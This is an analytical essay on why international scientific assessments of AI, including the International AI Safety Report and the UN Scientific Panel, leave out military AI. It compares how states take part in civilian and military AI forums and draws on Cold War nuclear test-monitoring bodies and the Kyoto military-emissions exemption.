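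A contested vote would have ended the Panel's claim to universal support, which the European Union welcomed in August 2025 as "a strong signal to the world". Under the silence procedure, one objection is enough to reopen a draft, so a single determined state can outweigh many that would mildly prefer a broader mandate. Co-facilitators who wanted an agreement by the end of the summer had a strong incentive to accept a limit on the mandate that nobody was resisting. This account fits the drafts well, although no participant has confirmed it.

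Blocking is less of a danger for the Safety Report because its Expert Advisory Panel can comment but not veto. A dissatisfied government could still withdraw its nominee, though it is unclear whether rival states would do so.

### The sponsoring ministries lack authority over defence

The Safety Report came out of science and economic ministries. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the 2025 edition, and the American nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel came from the Department of Commerce. A science minister can commission a review of published research on chatbots, but has no power to open a defence ministry's files or speak for it abroad. No document gives this as the reason for excluding military AI, but two European legal texts show how a lack of authority, or a wish to protect another institution's authority, can lead to such an exclusion.

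The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets safety and transparency rules for AI sold or used in the Union. Article 2(3) says the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body they entrust with the work. It also exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. It also applies to systems outside the EU market if people in the Union use their output only for these purposes.

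The law's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties. For defence, it also argues that public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The act does not apply to image-recognition software that a company builds for an army and nobody else uses. If a police force later adopts the same software, the act applies to that use. If the company sells one product to both hospitals and armies, it must comply with the act, although the army's military use stays exempt. Companies that sell general-purpose models commercially therefore remain under the law even when a defence ministry is among their customers. Bruun and colleagues describe a voluntary code that helps these companies comply. It directs developers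 of the most capable models to assess four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The other text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. The drafters had little choice on defence, because the Council's 1949 founding statute puts it outside the organisation's remit. They had no such constraint on national security, so that exemption was a political decision.

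These precedents give only limited support to the exclusions in the assessments. Both texts create legal duties, while a scientific report that binds nobody intrudes much less on a defence ministry. A body that cannot regulate armies may still be able to describe what they do. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, approaching the subject through human rights law.

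The argument is even weaker for the UN Panel. The General Assembly clearly has authority over the subject, since the UN Charter allows it to discuss disarmament and it adopts resolutions on autonomous weapons. But disarmament belongs to its First Committee, while the resolution on the Panel grew out of the talks on digital cooperation and went to the full Assembly without passing through any main committee. The diplomats who negotiated it may have regarded weapons as a matter for their First Committee colleagues. If so, they were following a habit that the Assembly could change.

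The UN resolution's exclusion is broader than the AI Act's because it does not contain the word "exclusively". If it had excluded only systems built or used exclusively for military purposes, the Panel could have discussed what happens when an army adopts a commercial language model, at least as far as published evidence allowed.

### "General-purpose AI" already leaves out most weapons

On this view, leaving out weapons required no separate decision. Most AI weapons use narrow AI, so they fell outside the Safety Report's scope when Bengio limited it to general-purpose AI, and the reasons he gave for that limit were unrelated to the military.

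This explains much of the Safety Report's scope. A team with a year to write about language models and agents would have had to recruit different specialists to cover radar and missile guidance. It also explains why the report leaves out narrow systems in medicine and banking, which governments are not especially secretive about.

The restriction to general-purpose AI does not fully explain the omission. It already ruled out narrow military AI, yet the interim report also excluded such systems by name, perhaps to reassure governments or to answer readers who wondered why weapons were not covered. The restriction also does not explain why there is no chapter on armed forces that use general-purpose models. That gap matters more each year as defence ministries buy such models from the leading AI companies.

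The argument does not work at all for the UN Panel, which discusses narrow AI in farming and medicine. It could have discussed narrow AI in weapons just as easily if the resolution had allowed it.

### Does the exclusion leave out the most dangerous uses?

As soon as the Assembly adopted the resolution, some people who work on AI safety objected that it left out the area where reckless use of AI is most likely. An army that fears an enemy's progress has a reason to field a system before testing it properly. Mistakes can kill people or escalate a crisis, and secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing problems early. If this is right, the assessments give governments the least help where errors do the most harm. Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights made a related complaint about the AI Act, arguing that a government could escape the rules by declaring that a system served national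 security.

Not everyone agrees that the assessments need to cover military AI. The existing assessments already cover engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control, the risks that most worry some researchers. Armed forces also have some reasons for caution that a start-up may lack, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target endangers their own troops. Many states must review the legality of new weapons before adopting them. Vorontsov went further and told the Assembly's disarmament committee that weapons with AI can be more accurate than human operators and can reduce the harm that weapons cause. He saw no convincing grounds for additional restrictions.

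His claim about accuracy is empirical. It may be true of some weapons in some conditions and false of others, and working out which is ordinary work for a scientific panel. But the UN body best placed to do this is not allowed to examine the question, so Russia and its critics can keep disputing the claim without having to face a common review of the evidence.

Defenders of the exclusion reply that the assessments still cover much of the technology that armies use. Bengio made this point to the Assembly when he answered Russia. He said the Panel had avoided military applications but was free to examine dangers from criminals and terrorists, which arise because knowledge that helps a model write software can also help it attack computers. Maria Ressa, his co-chair, conceded that a text on which 40 scientists must agree drifts towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern,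 not the ceiling". On this view, it is better to publish an incomplete account that every government will read than a complete one that some will reject.

Ressa also reported that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and scientists from rival countries had easily reached consensus on most issues. Defenders can fairly cite this as a success, but the members did not have to agree on anything about each other's armed forces, so their experience is a poor guide to how they would have handled that subject.

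The defenders' reply is convincing about what AI models can do, which does not depend on who uses them, but much less so about how armed forces behave. Testing a commercial model cannot show whether an army tests its targeting software before using it, how long an officer has to question a recommendation, or what happens when the officer disagrees.

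## Does leaving it out keep rival states taking part?

Researchers could test whether the exclusion keeps rival states taking part by comparing how governments treat civilian assessments with how they behave in forums that discuss military AI. They would then need to look for other explanations of any difference.

### What the claim predicts

If the exclusion keeps rival states taking part, we would expect a government that refuses to support texts on military AI to still join civilian assessments, and to sometimes name the military subject as its reason for refusing. We would also expect no major power to turn against a civilian assessment while the exclusion is in force, unless it has an unrelated grievance.

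Leaving out military AI might be enough to bring rival states into an assessment, or it might be necessary because they would stay out of any assessment that covered it. A single rival that opposes a civilian assessment shows that the exclusion isn't enough, but only a rival that joins an assessment covering military AI could show that it isn't necessary. Most defenders of the exclusion would probably settle for the weaker claim that it makes rivals more likely to join.

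Some ways of taking part commit a government to much more than others. Letting a citizen serve on a panel in a personal capacity commits it to almost nothing. Nominating a reviewer commits it to a little more, because the government associates itself with the process, although it need not accept the result. Endorsing a declaration means accepting its principles in public. A government might therefore refuse to sign a declaration on military AI but still be willing to send a scientist to review a report on the same subject.

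### Participation in civilian assessments

Bengio listed 30 countries as nominating experts to the Safety Report in 2025. All but the United States appear on the 2026 list in Bengio and colleagues. A list from IISD, a research institute that follows international negotiations, also omits the United States. The 2026 edition does not explain the change. Its scope was narrower than the 2025 edition's, so the United States is very unlikely to have left because the report was moving closer to military matters.

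American scientists and companies continued to take part. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers. The Chinese government kept its nominee, but Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the 2025 reviewers, is not on the 2026 list.

The simpler explanation for Russia's absence from both lists is that the advisory panel draws on the countries that attended the Bletchley summit, and Russia did not attend.

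The UN Scientific Panel began with more agreement. The General Assembly adopted the Panel's resolution, 79/325, without a vote in August 2025. That same morning, according to the United Nations, the United States cast the only vote against a different text, on UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. The United States was evidently willing to object alone that day, so the fact that it did not call for a vote on the Panel suggests that it found the resolution acceptable at the time.

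Less than six months later, when the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 members, the United States objected and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

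The United States objected even though no country had more experts on the proposed list, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The American representative appealed to national sovereignty and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on its core missions, which she said included international peace and security, and to stop trying to regulate technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition" in this century. The Panel cannot regulate anything, but her remark about competition is awkward for defenders of excluding military AI. If a government regards civilian AI as a strategic asset, it will still see a risk in an assessment that leaves out weapons.

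Ukraine abstained because of an expert from Russia, a rival state. Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert, who he said managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Keeping military AI out of the Panel's mandate could not have resolved this objection to an individual expert.

Governments that hope for training, technology and a say in AI governance have reasons to take part in the Panel that are unrelated to the military exclusion. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran said that developing countries must be heard. The Group of 77 and China welcomed the proposed experts.

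A purely civilian text can also divide states sharply. In late November 2026, Russia brought a draft resolution on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The draft left out military uses, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). It affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI for development and addressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, while Kommersant gave 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

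Leaving out military AI was not enough to unite the committee. The United States said that the Russian draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which may also have reduced support for it.

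China has also declined to support a civilian text. It joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but did not support the ministerial statement that 27 states and the European Union backed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in the Stockholm institute's yearbook, call China's reasons unclear and mention speculation that the summit seemed to promote a Western-centred view. Yet a Chinese nominee had reviewed the interim Safety Report, a main item at the same summit, so China apparently found it easier to help with an assessment than to sign a declaration.

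### Participation in forums on military AI

Outside the UN, the main forum is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands launched in 2023. Each summit has produced a document of non-binding principles or actions for governments to endorse. The latest was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Initially, 35 of the 85 states present signed, and the United States and China did not, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 states, including Pakistan but not India, Israel or Russia.

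The documents from the 2023 Hague and 2024 Seoul summits each won about 60 endorsements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The United States endorsed both. Palayer and Bruun put the 2024 total at 63 and report that China, India and Israel attended the Seoul summit without endorsing its document. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

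Sources disagree about whether China signed the 2023 document in The Hague. Dawn says that China was missing from both earlier documents, but news reports at the time listed it as a signatory in The Hague. Either way, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the A Coruña document was the first that neither China nor the United States supported.

Delegates in A Coruña said some governments hesitated to sign joint agreements of any kind because relations between the United States and its European allies were tense and their future was uncertain. The same worry could discourage states from signing a civilian text.

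The General Assembly passes resolutions on military AI by large majorities over the opposition of a few powerful states. The 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain passed 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions and Russia and North Korea voting against. A year later, a successor resolution calling for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva passed 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States and Israel joined the opponents. China neither opposed nor abstained in either vote.

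The United States followed a similar pattern on the autonomous weapons resolutions, voting for the text in 2024 and against it in 2025. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. Bruun and colleagues think the new American administration, rising international tension and objections to the wording are likely explanations. The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with Russia also against and China among 7 abstainers. Support was almost unchanged in autumn 2026, judging by Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

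Rivals have also stayed in the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, where any of them can block a result. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November a conference under the treaty that governs the group agreed to further talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), American and Russian opposition weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

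Cybersecurity is another sensitive subject that has not driven rivals away. In its *Explanation of vote* after the 2025 vote on military AI, the United States also said it was pleased to join consensus on a UN resolution about information security. It accepted the permanent body that would continue those talks, provided the body did not add exorbitant costs. Its main complaint about the previous working group's final report was that the report mentioned gender and the UN's development goals. Russia had praised the same group, even though the group's subject includes how states behave towards each other's networks.

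The table compares the three largest powers across these forums. The tallies list only states that opposed or abstained, so "not opposed" means that a state either voted in favour or did not vote.

| Forum or text | Military AI in scope? | United States | China | Russia | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 edition | No | Nominated an expert | Nominated an expert | Not on the list | 30 countries |
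| Resolution creating the UN Panel, August 2025 | No | Did not call a vote | Did not call a vote | Did not call a vote | Adopted without a vote |
| Safety Report, 2026 edition | No | Not on the list | Nominated an expert | Not on the list | 29 countries |
| Appointment of the UN Panel, February 2026 | No | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed | 117 to 2, 2 abstentions |
| Russian draft on civilian AI, November 2026 | No | Against | Not reported | In favour | 79 to 57, 47 abstentions |
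| REAIM summit, 2023 | Yes | Endorsed | Accounts conflict | Did not endorse | About 60 endorsements |
| REAIM summit, 2024 | Yes | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Not invited | 63 endorsements |
| REAIM summit, 2026 | Yes | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 45 endorsements |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Yes | Not opposed | Not opposed | Against | 159 to 2, 5 abstentions |
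| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Yes | Against | Not opposed | Against | 167 to 5, 5 abstentions |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Yes | Against | Abstained | Against | 164 to 6, 7 abstentions |
| Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons | Yes | Takes part | Takes part | Takes part | Works by consensus |

### Why the exclusion is not enough

The American record shows that leaving out military AI is not enough to keep a state taking part. The civilian Safety Report appeared on 3 February 2026 without an American nominee. Two days later the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña declaration on military AI, and a week after that it voted against the members of the UN Panel, which is also civilian.

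A comparison over time supports the same conclusion. In 2024 the United States endorsed the Seoul document on military AI, voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons and had a nominee reviewing the Safety Report. By early 2026 it had reversed its position on all three. The civilian assessments still left out military AI, so if the exclusion had been protecting American participation, American support for them should have held up better than support for the military texts. It did not, except that Washington stayed silent in August 2025. The change of president in January 2025 is a simpler explanation for the pattern.

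American diplomats also cited national sovereignty in opposing both the military resolution and the civilian Panel. On the resolution, they said that the United States would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called such efforts a violation of sovereignty. They added that they welcomed engagement outside the UN, but the REAIM summits and the Safety Report are both outside the UN, and the United States did not support or join either in 2026. Dislike of the UN therefore explains only part of the American position.

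The exclusion may still have helped. If the mandate had included weapons, Washington might have called a vote on the Panel earlier or persuaded more states to oppose it. Two Americans still serve on the Panel, and American companies still help to review the Safety Report. But removing one subject is unlikely to win over a government that distrusts international work on AI in general.

### Do states object to the subject or to the forum?

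Israel fits the defenders' account better than the United States does. It nominated an expert to both editions of the Safety Report and joined the European Union's statement welcoming the UN Panel. But it did not endorse the REAIM documents of 2024 and 2026, and it voted against the military AI and autonomous weapons resolutions in 2025. India also took part in both civilian assessments and did not endorse the last two REAIM documents. The exclusion may therefore matter more to these states than to the United States.

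China's record fits the claim only in part. China has supported both civilian assessments while keeping its distance from the later REAIM documents and the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, roughly as the claim predicts. But in December 2024, three months after declining the Seoul document, it did not oppose the UN resolution on military AI. Palayer and Bruun describe that resolution as carrying the spirit of the Seoul document into the UN, but without the document's reference to weapons of mass destruction. Both texts concerned military AI, so the subject alone cannot explain why China treated them differently. The missing reference may have made the resolution easier to accept, or China may have preferred the UN to a summit run by American allies and partners.

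Russia is the strongest case for the claim, since it takes part in civilian work at the UN, opposes resolutions on military AI and has asked the Panel to stay out of the subject. But its stated reasons are mostly about process. When it voted against the 2024 resolution, it complained that the text would fragment existing talks and pre-empt future rules, that key terms were unclear, that some criteria had no basis in international law, and that its drafters represented a non-inclusive group of states. Most of these complaints could also apply to a civilian text.

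Governments do not always give their real reasons. A state that feared exposing its weaknesses could complain about procedure instead. Still, Russia's conduct in Geneva suggests that voting rules matter a great deal. It takes part in detailed talks about autonomous weapons in a group where it can block the result, and votes against military texts in an Assembly where it can be outvoted. The United States did much the same in 2025. An assessment whose advisory panel can comment but not veto offers governments less protection than the Geneva group does, but it also commits them to less, because nobody has to accept its findings.

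The one good example of leaving out a subject to gain support is the political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which the United States launched in February 2023. Few states endorsed it at first, partly because it mentioned AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which some governments thought would legitimise those weapons. American officials dropped the passage and issued a revised version in November 2023. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Palayer and Bruun. Removing a contentious passage can evidently make a text easier to accept, although these governments objected to nuclear weapons on principle and were not protecting secrets from a rival. The revised declaration was also still entirely about military AI.

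### Would rivals stay without the exclusion?

The cases so far don't show whether excluding military AI is necessary to keep rival states taking part. No international scientific assessment of AI has included military uses on equal terms with civilian ones and then invited rival governments to nominate experts. The REAIM summits and UN resolutions are imperfect substitutes, because governments were deciding whether to support principles or a diplomatic process, not whether to nominate experts. Participation depends too on who issues the invitations and how each forum makes decisions. Negotiators may also have left out military AI where they expected the most resistance, which would make a simple comparison between civilian and military forums misleading.

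The votes give a rough idea of how much open opposition a wider UN mandate might attract. Only five states voted against the military AI resolution in 2025, and many more states voted for it than for Russia's civilian draft a year later, so a wider mandate would probably have passed, though only in a contested vote. But a government that tolerates three days of discussion in Geneva might resist much harder if scientists were to compare its targeting software with a rival's.

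For the Safety Report, the practical question is mostly about China, the only one of the three largest powers that still has a nominee. China might withdraw its nominee if a future edition examined its armed forces, but it might also stay, since it takes part in the Geneva talks and has not opposed either UN resolution on military AI. Israel and India could leave too, and losing them would matter in regions where neighbours suspect each other's military programmes.

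A withdrawal from the UN Scientific Panel would look different, because no government can formally recall a member. A Russian scientist could remain on the Panel while Russian officials dismissed its reports, and an American already serves despite Washington's opposing vote. If excluding military AI helps the Panel, it probably does so by making governments more likely to read and use its work, which members' nationalities don't show.

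## Have rival states ever shared a scientific assessment of a military subject?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined three international bodies that assessed the science of nuclear weapons tests. Their scientists studied radioactive fallout and ways of detecting explosions, and mostly avoided assessing the quality of each other's weapons. In the climate talks of the 1990s, by contrast, governments exempted some military emissions at American urging, but the United States still did not join the agreement.

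### The atomic radiation committee

By 1955 nuclear tests were spreading radioactive debris around the world. That December the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation to collect and evaluate information on how radiation affects people and the environment. The United States had put the subject on the agenda. American officials wrote that properly safeguarded tests did not threaten human health, so they probably expected the science to be reassuring. The Soviet Union wanted the resolution to also address a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to testing.

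The debate, summarised in the United Nations' *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955), resembled the later one about AI. Britain's delegate called the military aspects of atomic energy "quite out of place", and the Americans held that a weapons ban was a matter for the UN's Disarmament Commission. The Soviet delegate replied that explosions were the chief source of radioactivity and that the two subjects were closely linked. Britain also argued that genetic damage from peaceful uses mattered as much as damage from fallout. The scientific committee's eventual mandate covered radiation from every source, which let it measure the bombs' effects on people without discussing the bombs themselves.

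The experts came from fifteen countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Czechoslovakia, India and Egypt (Herran 2013, *From unscare to UNSCEAR*). The draft resolution accepted data only from members of the UN or its specialised agencies, which shut out Communist China. India and the Soviet Union objected to this.

The members estimated radiation doses and their likely effects. A United Nations working paper for their 1958 report calculated how much strontium-90 would build up in human bone and how much radiation would reach the marrow over 70 years. Strontium-90 is a fission product that the body stores in bone because it behaves like calcium. Similar measurements had a military use. Herran notes that the superpowers set up their first networks for monitoring radioactivity in the late 1940s, for surveillance, and the United States discovered the first Soviet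 bomb test in 1949 from debris collected by its aircraft.

The committee declined to tell governments what to do. In 1958 its members voted 10 to 3, with 2 abstentions, against a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate end to testing. They recorded the vote in a footnote, much as the first Safety Report's rules would later allow. They agreed that reducing people's exposure would benefit health, but held that decisions about controlling the sources were outside the scope of their work.

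Governments drew their own conclusions from the report, and some delegates in the Assembly that year cited it as a reason why stopping tests was urgent, according to UN records. Australia told the UN in 2010 that the committee's early work had laid the scientific ground for the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. That is generous to the committee, because the treaty came five years after the report and followed the Cuban missile crisis. The committee continued after the dispute ended and still assesses radiation for the UN.

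### The 1958 Conference of Experts

The next body dealt more directly with a military question, whether one side could detect the other's secret bomb tests. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated a test ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had rejected such talks as a delaying tactic, but accepted them in May 1958. TIME's *Down to Business* reported that the Soviet Union threatened to boycott the conference shortly before it opened.

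The experts met in Geneva that July and August, with the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. The historian Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* how political divisions in Washington shaped the American delegation. The delegation included Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a test ban, and Robert Bacher, who moderately favoured one. Officials considered its chairman neutral.

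In 30 sessions the experts assessed how well they could detect explosions from sound waves, seismic waves, radioactive debris and radio signals. They recommended no specific method for explosions at altitudes above 30 to 50 kilometres because nobody had experience of them, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. Underground explosions were the hardest problem, and the experts had seismic measurements from only one, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

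They nevertheless agreed that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land that would have identified about 90% of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100. The final report gave the figure as "from twenty to 100" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*), so both sides could sign it while keeping their own estimates.

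The experts did not discuss whether governments should stop testing or how good any country's bombs were. The United States also kept some of its detection abilities secret. The U.S. State Department has published a 1958 American study on monitoring a test suspension, but censors removed passages about how well the existing system could detect Soviet tests.

Their agreement broke down when more data became available. In October 1958 the United States carried out seven more underground explosions, five of which produced significant seismic waves. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were much harder to identify than the conference had assumed. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, then sent experts to a second round of talks in November 1959.

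The two delegations disagreed about almost everything that affected the answer. Soviet scientists criticized the American seismograph, left out readings from stations they considered unreliable, and used a different magnitude scale. They also rejected an American theory that a country could hide a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a huge cavity. In the table, *M* is the seismic magnitude of an explosion, *Y* is its yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10.

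| Question | American answer, 1959 | Soviet answer, 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| How does magnitude depend on yield? | *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* | *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* |
| What magnitude does a one-kiloton explosion have? | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| How many earthquakes a year are larger than that? | 25,000 | 3,000 |
| How does a large cavity affect the signal? | Weakens it by up to 300 times | Has little effect, or strengthens it |

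The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the sides disagreed most about small explosions, the kind a cheating state would choose. A low magnitude meant monitors would have to pick out a secret test from many more earthquakes. The 1958 conference had put the number at 10,000 a year, and each delegation revised that estimate in the direction that suited its government.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The Americans Hans Bethe, who supported arms control, and Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, both defended the cavity theory. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the American scientists to disagree. The science was uncertain enough that each group could sincerely interpret it in its own favour.

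In 1963 the nuclear powers at the talks banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but left underground tests legal, partly because they doubted that they could monitor them. Seismic monitoring later proved far more effective than the early negotiators had thought. The dispute over monitoring also led the US Department of Defense to increase government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, which improved the research.

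### The Group of Scientific Experts

Two researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded in the 1970s that occasional meetings of experts would never settle the matter. Sweden proposed a standing group instead, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments appointed its members, who were to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way to exchange the stations' data, and centres to process it.

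Experts from 27 countries took part in the group's first mandate, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan. Console's list shows no Soviet expert at the first session. An editorial in *Nature*, reprinted in NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1978), described the Soviet Union as hesitant at first but eventually fully cooperative. The Soviet Union even let the group use five Soviet stations in its calculations. France and China, both nuclear powers, did not take part, though China was an observer by 1984, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1984).

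The group worked by consensus and put summaries of national studies in appendices, which represented only the views of the countries concerned. Shared centres would distribute data, but the group left the most sensitive decision, whether an event was an earthquake or a bomb, to each government. The Soviet Union insisted that one of the centres be on its territory. Several delegates saw no technical need for more than one centre, but the group accepted a plan for several, "to achieve a reliability acceptable to all".

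The United States strongly opposed any treatment of how to estimate a weapon's yield, or explosive power, so the group moved the subject to an appendix, according to a confidential report by a Canadian member (Basham, 1977, *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*). A few months later, the Swedish convenor cut all the figures and tables from the appendix, along with a section on how the relationship between magnitude and yield differed at the American and Soviet test sites, according to another of his confidential reports (Basham, 1977, *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*). Basham thought the Swedes wanted to avoid controversy while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a test ban.

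The group then tested its network three times. In the first global trial, in 1984, stations mostly sent basic measurements, such as the arrival time and strength of a seismic wave. The second, in 1991, added full recordings of the waves. Experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. More than 50 countries took part in the third trial, which began in 1995 and continued after the group's last meeting in 1996. Most of the data in these trials came from natural earthquakes, so states could practise working together without revealing much about their weapons.

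The mandate for negotiating a complete test ban required governments to take the group's work into account, according to a text published by the Acronym Institute. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 with a monitoring system based partly on the group's design. Ten years later the system had more than 300 stations in some 90 countries, according to Dahlman in *The CTBT*. The experts had solved most of the technical problem, but governments still disagreed about whether to give up testing. The treaty has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

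### Military emissions under the climate treaties

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited greenhouse-gas emissions from industrialised countries. The US Department of Defense feared that the limits would restrict its forces and asked for a blanket exemption for all military operations and training. No other American agency supported the blanket exemption. The State Department strongly resisted seeking any exemption at Kyoto, according to *Climate Treaty* (1997), an internal memorandum written shortly before the conference. Some officials feared that seeking an exemption and failing to get it would do more political harm at home than not seeking one.

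The Pentagon got part of what it wanted. Countries could leave out of their national totals any emissions from multilateral operations in accordance with the UN Charter and from fuel sold for international shipping and aviation. Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, quoted in *National security and climate change* (2022), concludes from internal papers that this exemption was narrower than the Pentagon wanted, and narrower than the complete exemption for armed forces that campaigners often describe.

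American officials had hoped that protecting military operations would win the armed forces' public support and weaken political attacks on the agreement, but it did not satisfy opponents. The Ashbrook Center's *Global Warming vs. US National Security* called it naive or disingenuous to claim that an exemption for multilateral operations covered every conceivable use of American forces. Congress objected mainly because it wanted developing countries to take on more of the burden, according to the news agency IPS. The United States signed the protocol in 1998 but never ratified it.

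The other parties were left with an exemption designed largely for a country that had not joined. The 2015 Paris Agreement gives armed forces no automatic exemption, but it does not require countries to cut military emissions either, as Roll Call's *U.S. Military and Its Carbon Exemption* (2015) reported. Some governments publish partial figures on military emissions, but researchers still have to estimate the global total. The claim in *examining military exceptionalism and its overarching impact* that no official data exist is therefore too strong.

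Kyoto is an imperfect precedent for an AI assessment. It imposed costly obligations, while a government only has to tolerate the findings of a scientific report. The exemption was also smaller than the Pentagon had requested, so the case does not show what a full exemption would have achieved. Kyoto still shows that a state can get a military exemption it sought and remain unpersuaded because it has a bigger objection.

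### What the nuclear bodies avoided

The radiation committee assessed the effects of weapons, and the two later bodies assessed ways of detecting them. None compared American and Soviet warheads or asked which side was ahead. In the 1980s, scientists from both countries again limited themselves to effects when they jointly studied whether smoke from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter".

This boundary was hardest to maintain on the subject of yield. The scientists of 1959 needed the yields of some actual explosions to work out how magnitude depended on yield, and the United States supplied figures for its own. The seismologists of 1977 left out most of the subject. Rock under the American test site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate the size of Soviet explosions. In the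 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding an agreed limit of 150 kilotons, and many seismologists replied that the administration had not allowed enough for the difference in rock. A shared account of the two sites would have addressed that dispute directly.

In 1988 American scientists measured the yield of a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured the yield of an American one in Nevada. The two governments arranged this because they wanted to settle how to verify a treaty, and no international panel could have ordered it. It suggests that rivals leave the strength of each other's weapons out of shared assessments by choice, and can change their minds when both expect to gain.

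These cases weaken the argument that a military subject will drive rivals away. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on a military subject from 1976 until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although their work largely excluded weapon performance. But France and China did not take part in 1976, which gives the argument some support, as neither had joined the 1963 treaty and both were still testing. The sample is also biased, because proposals that governments rejected at the outset left no expert body to study. Both superpowers also had their own reasons to take part, since the Soviet Union wanted a test ban and the United States would not accept one without monitoring.

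### Why AI is harder to measure from outside

A state cannot keep fallout or seismic waves within its borders. A laboratory in Sweden could collect debris from a Soviet test, and a seismograph in Norway could detect an underground one, without Soviet permission. Joining a shared assessment therefore gave away less than it might seem, and a government that supplied false data risked being caught.

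Most military software gives off no such signal, and an army can change a program overnight. State hackers do leave traces on their victims' computers, and soldiers sometimes capture an enemy drone and take it apart. But the attacks that investigators discover and the drones that crash may not be typical.

Physical laws also let scientists apply results from one country to another, which they often cannot do with software tests. Once seismologists know how the rock differs, they can apply what they learned in Nevada to an explosion in Kazakhstan. Two countries' targeting programs may use different sensors and training data, so the error rate of one is weak evidence about the other. An AI body modeled on the nuclear ones would need a subject on which evidence from one country also applies to others.

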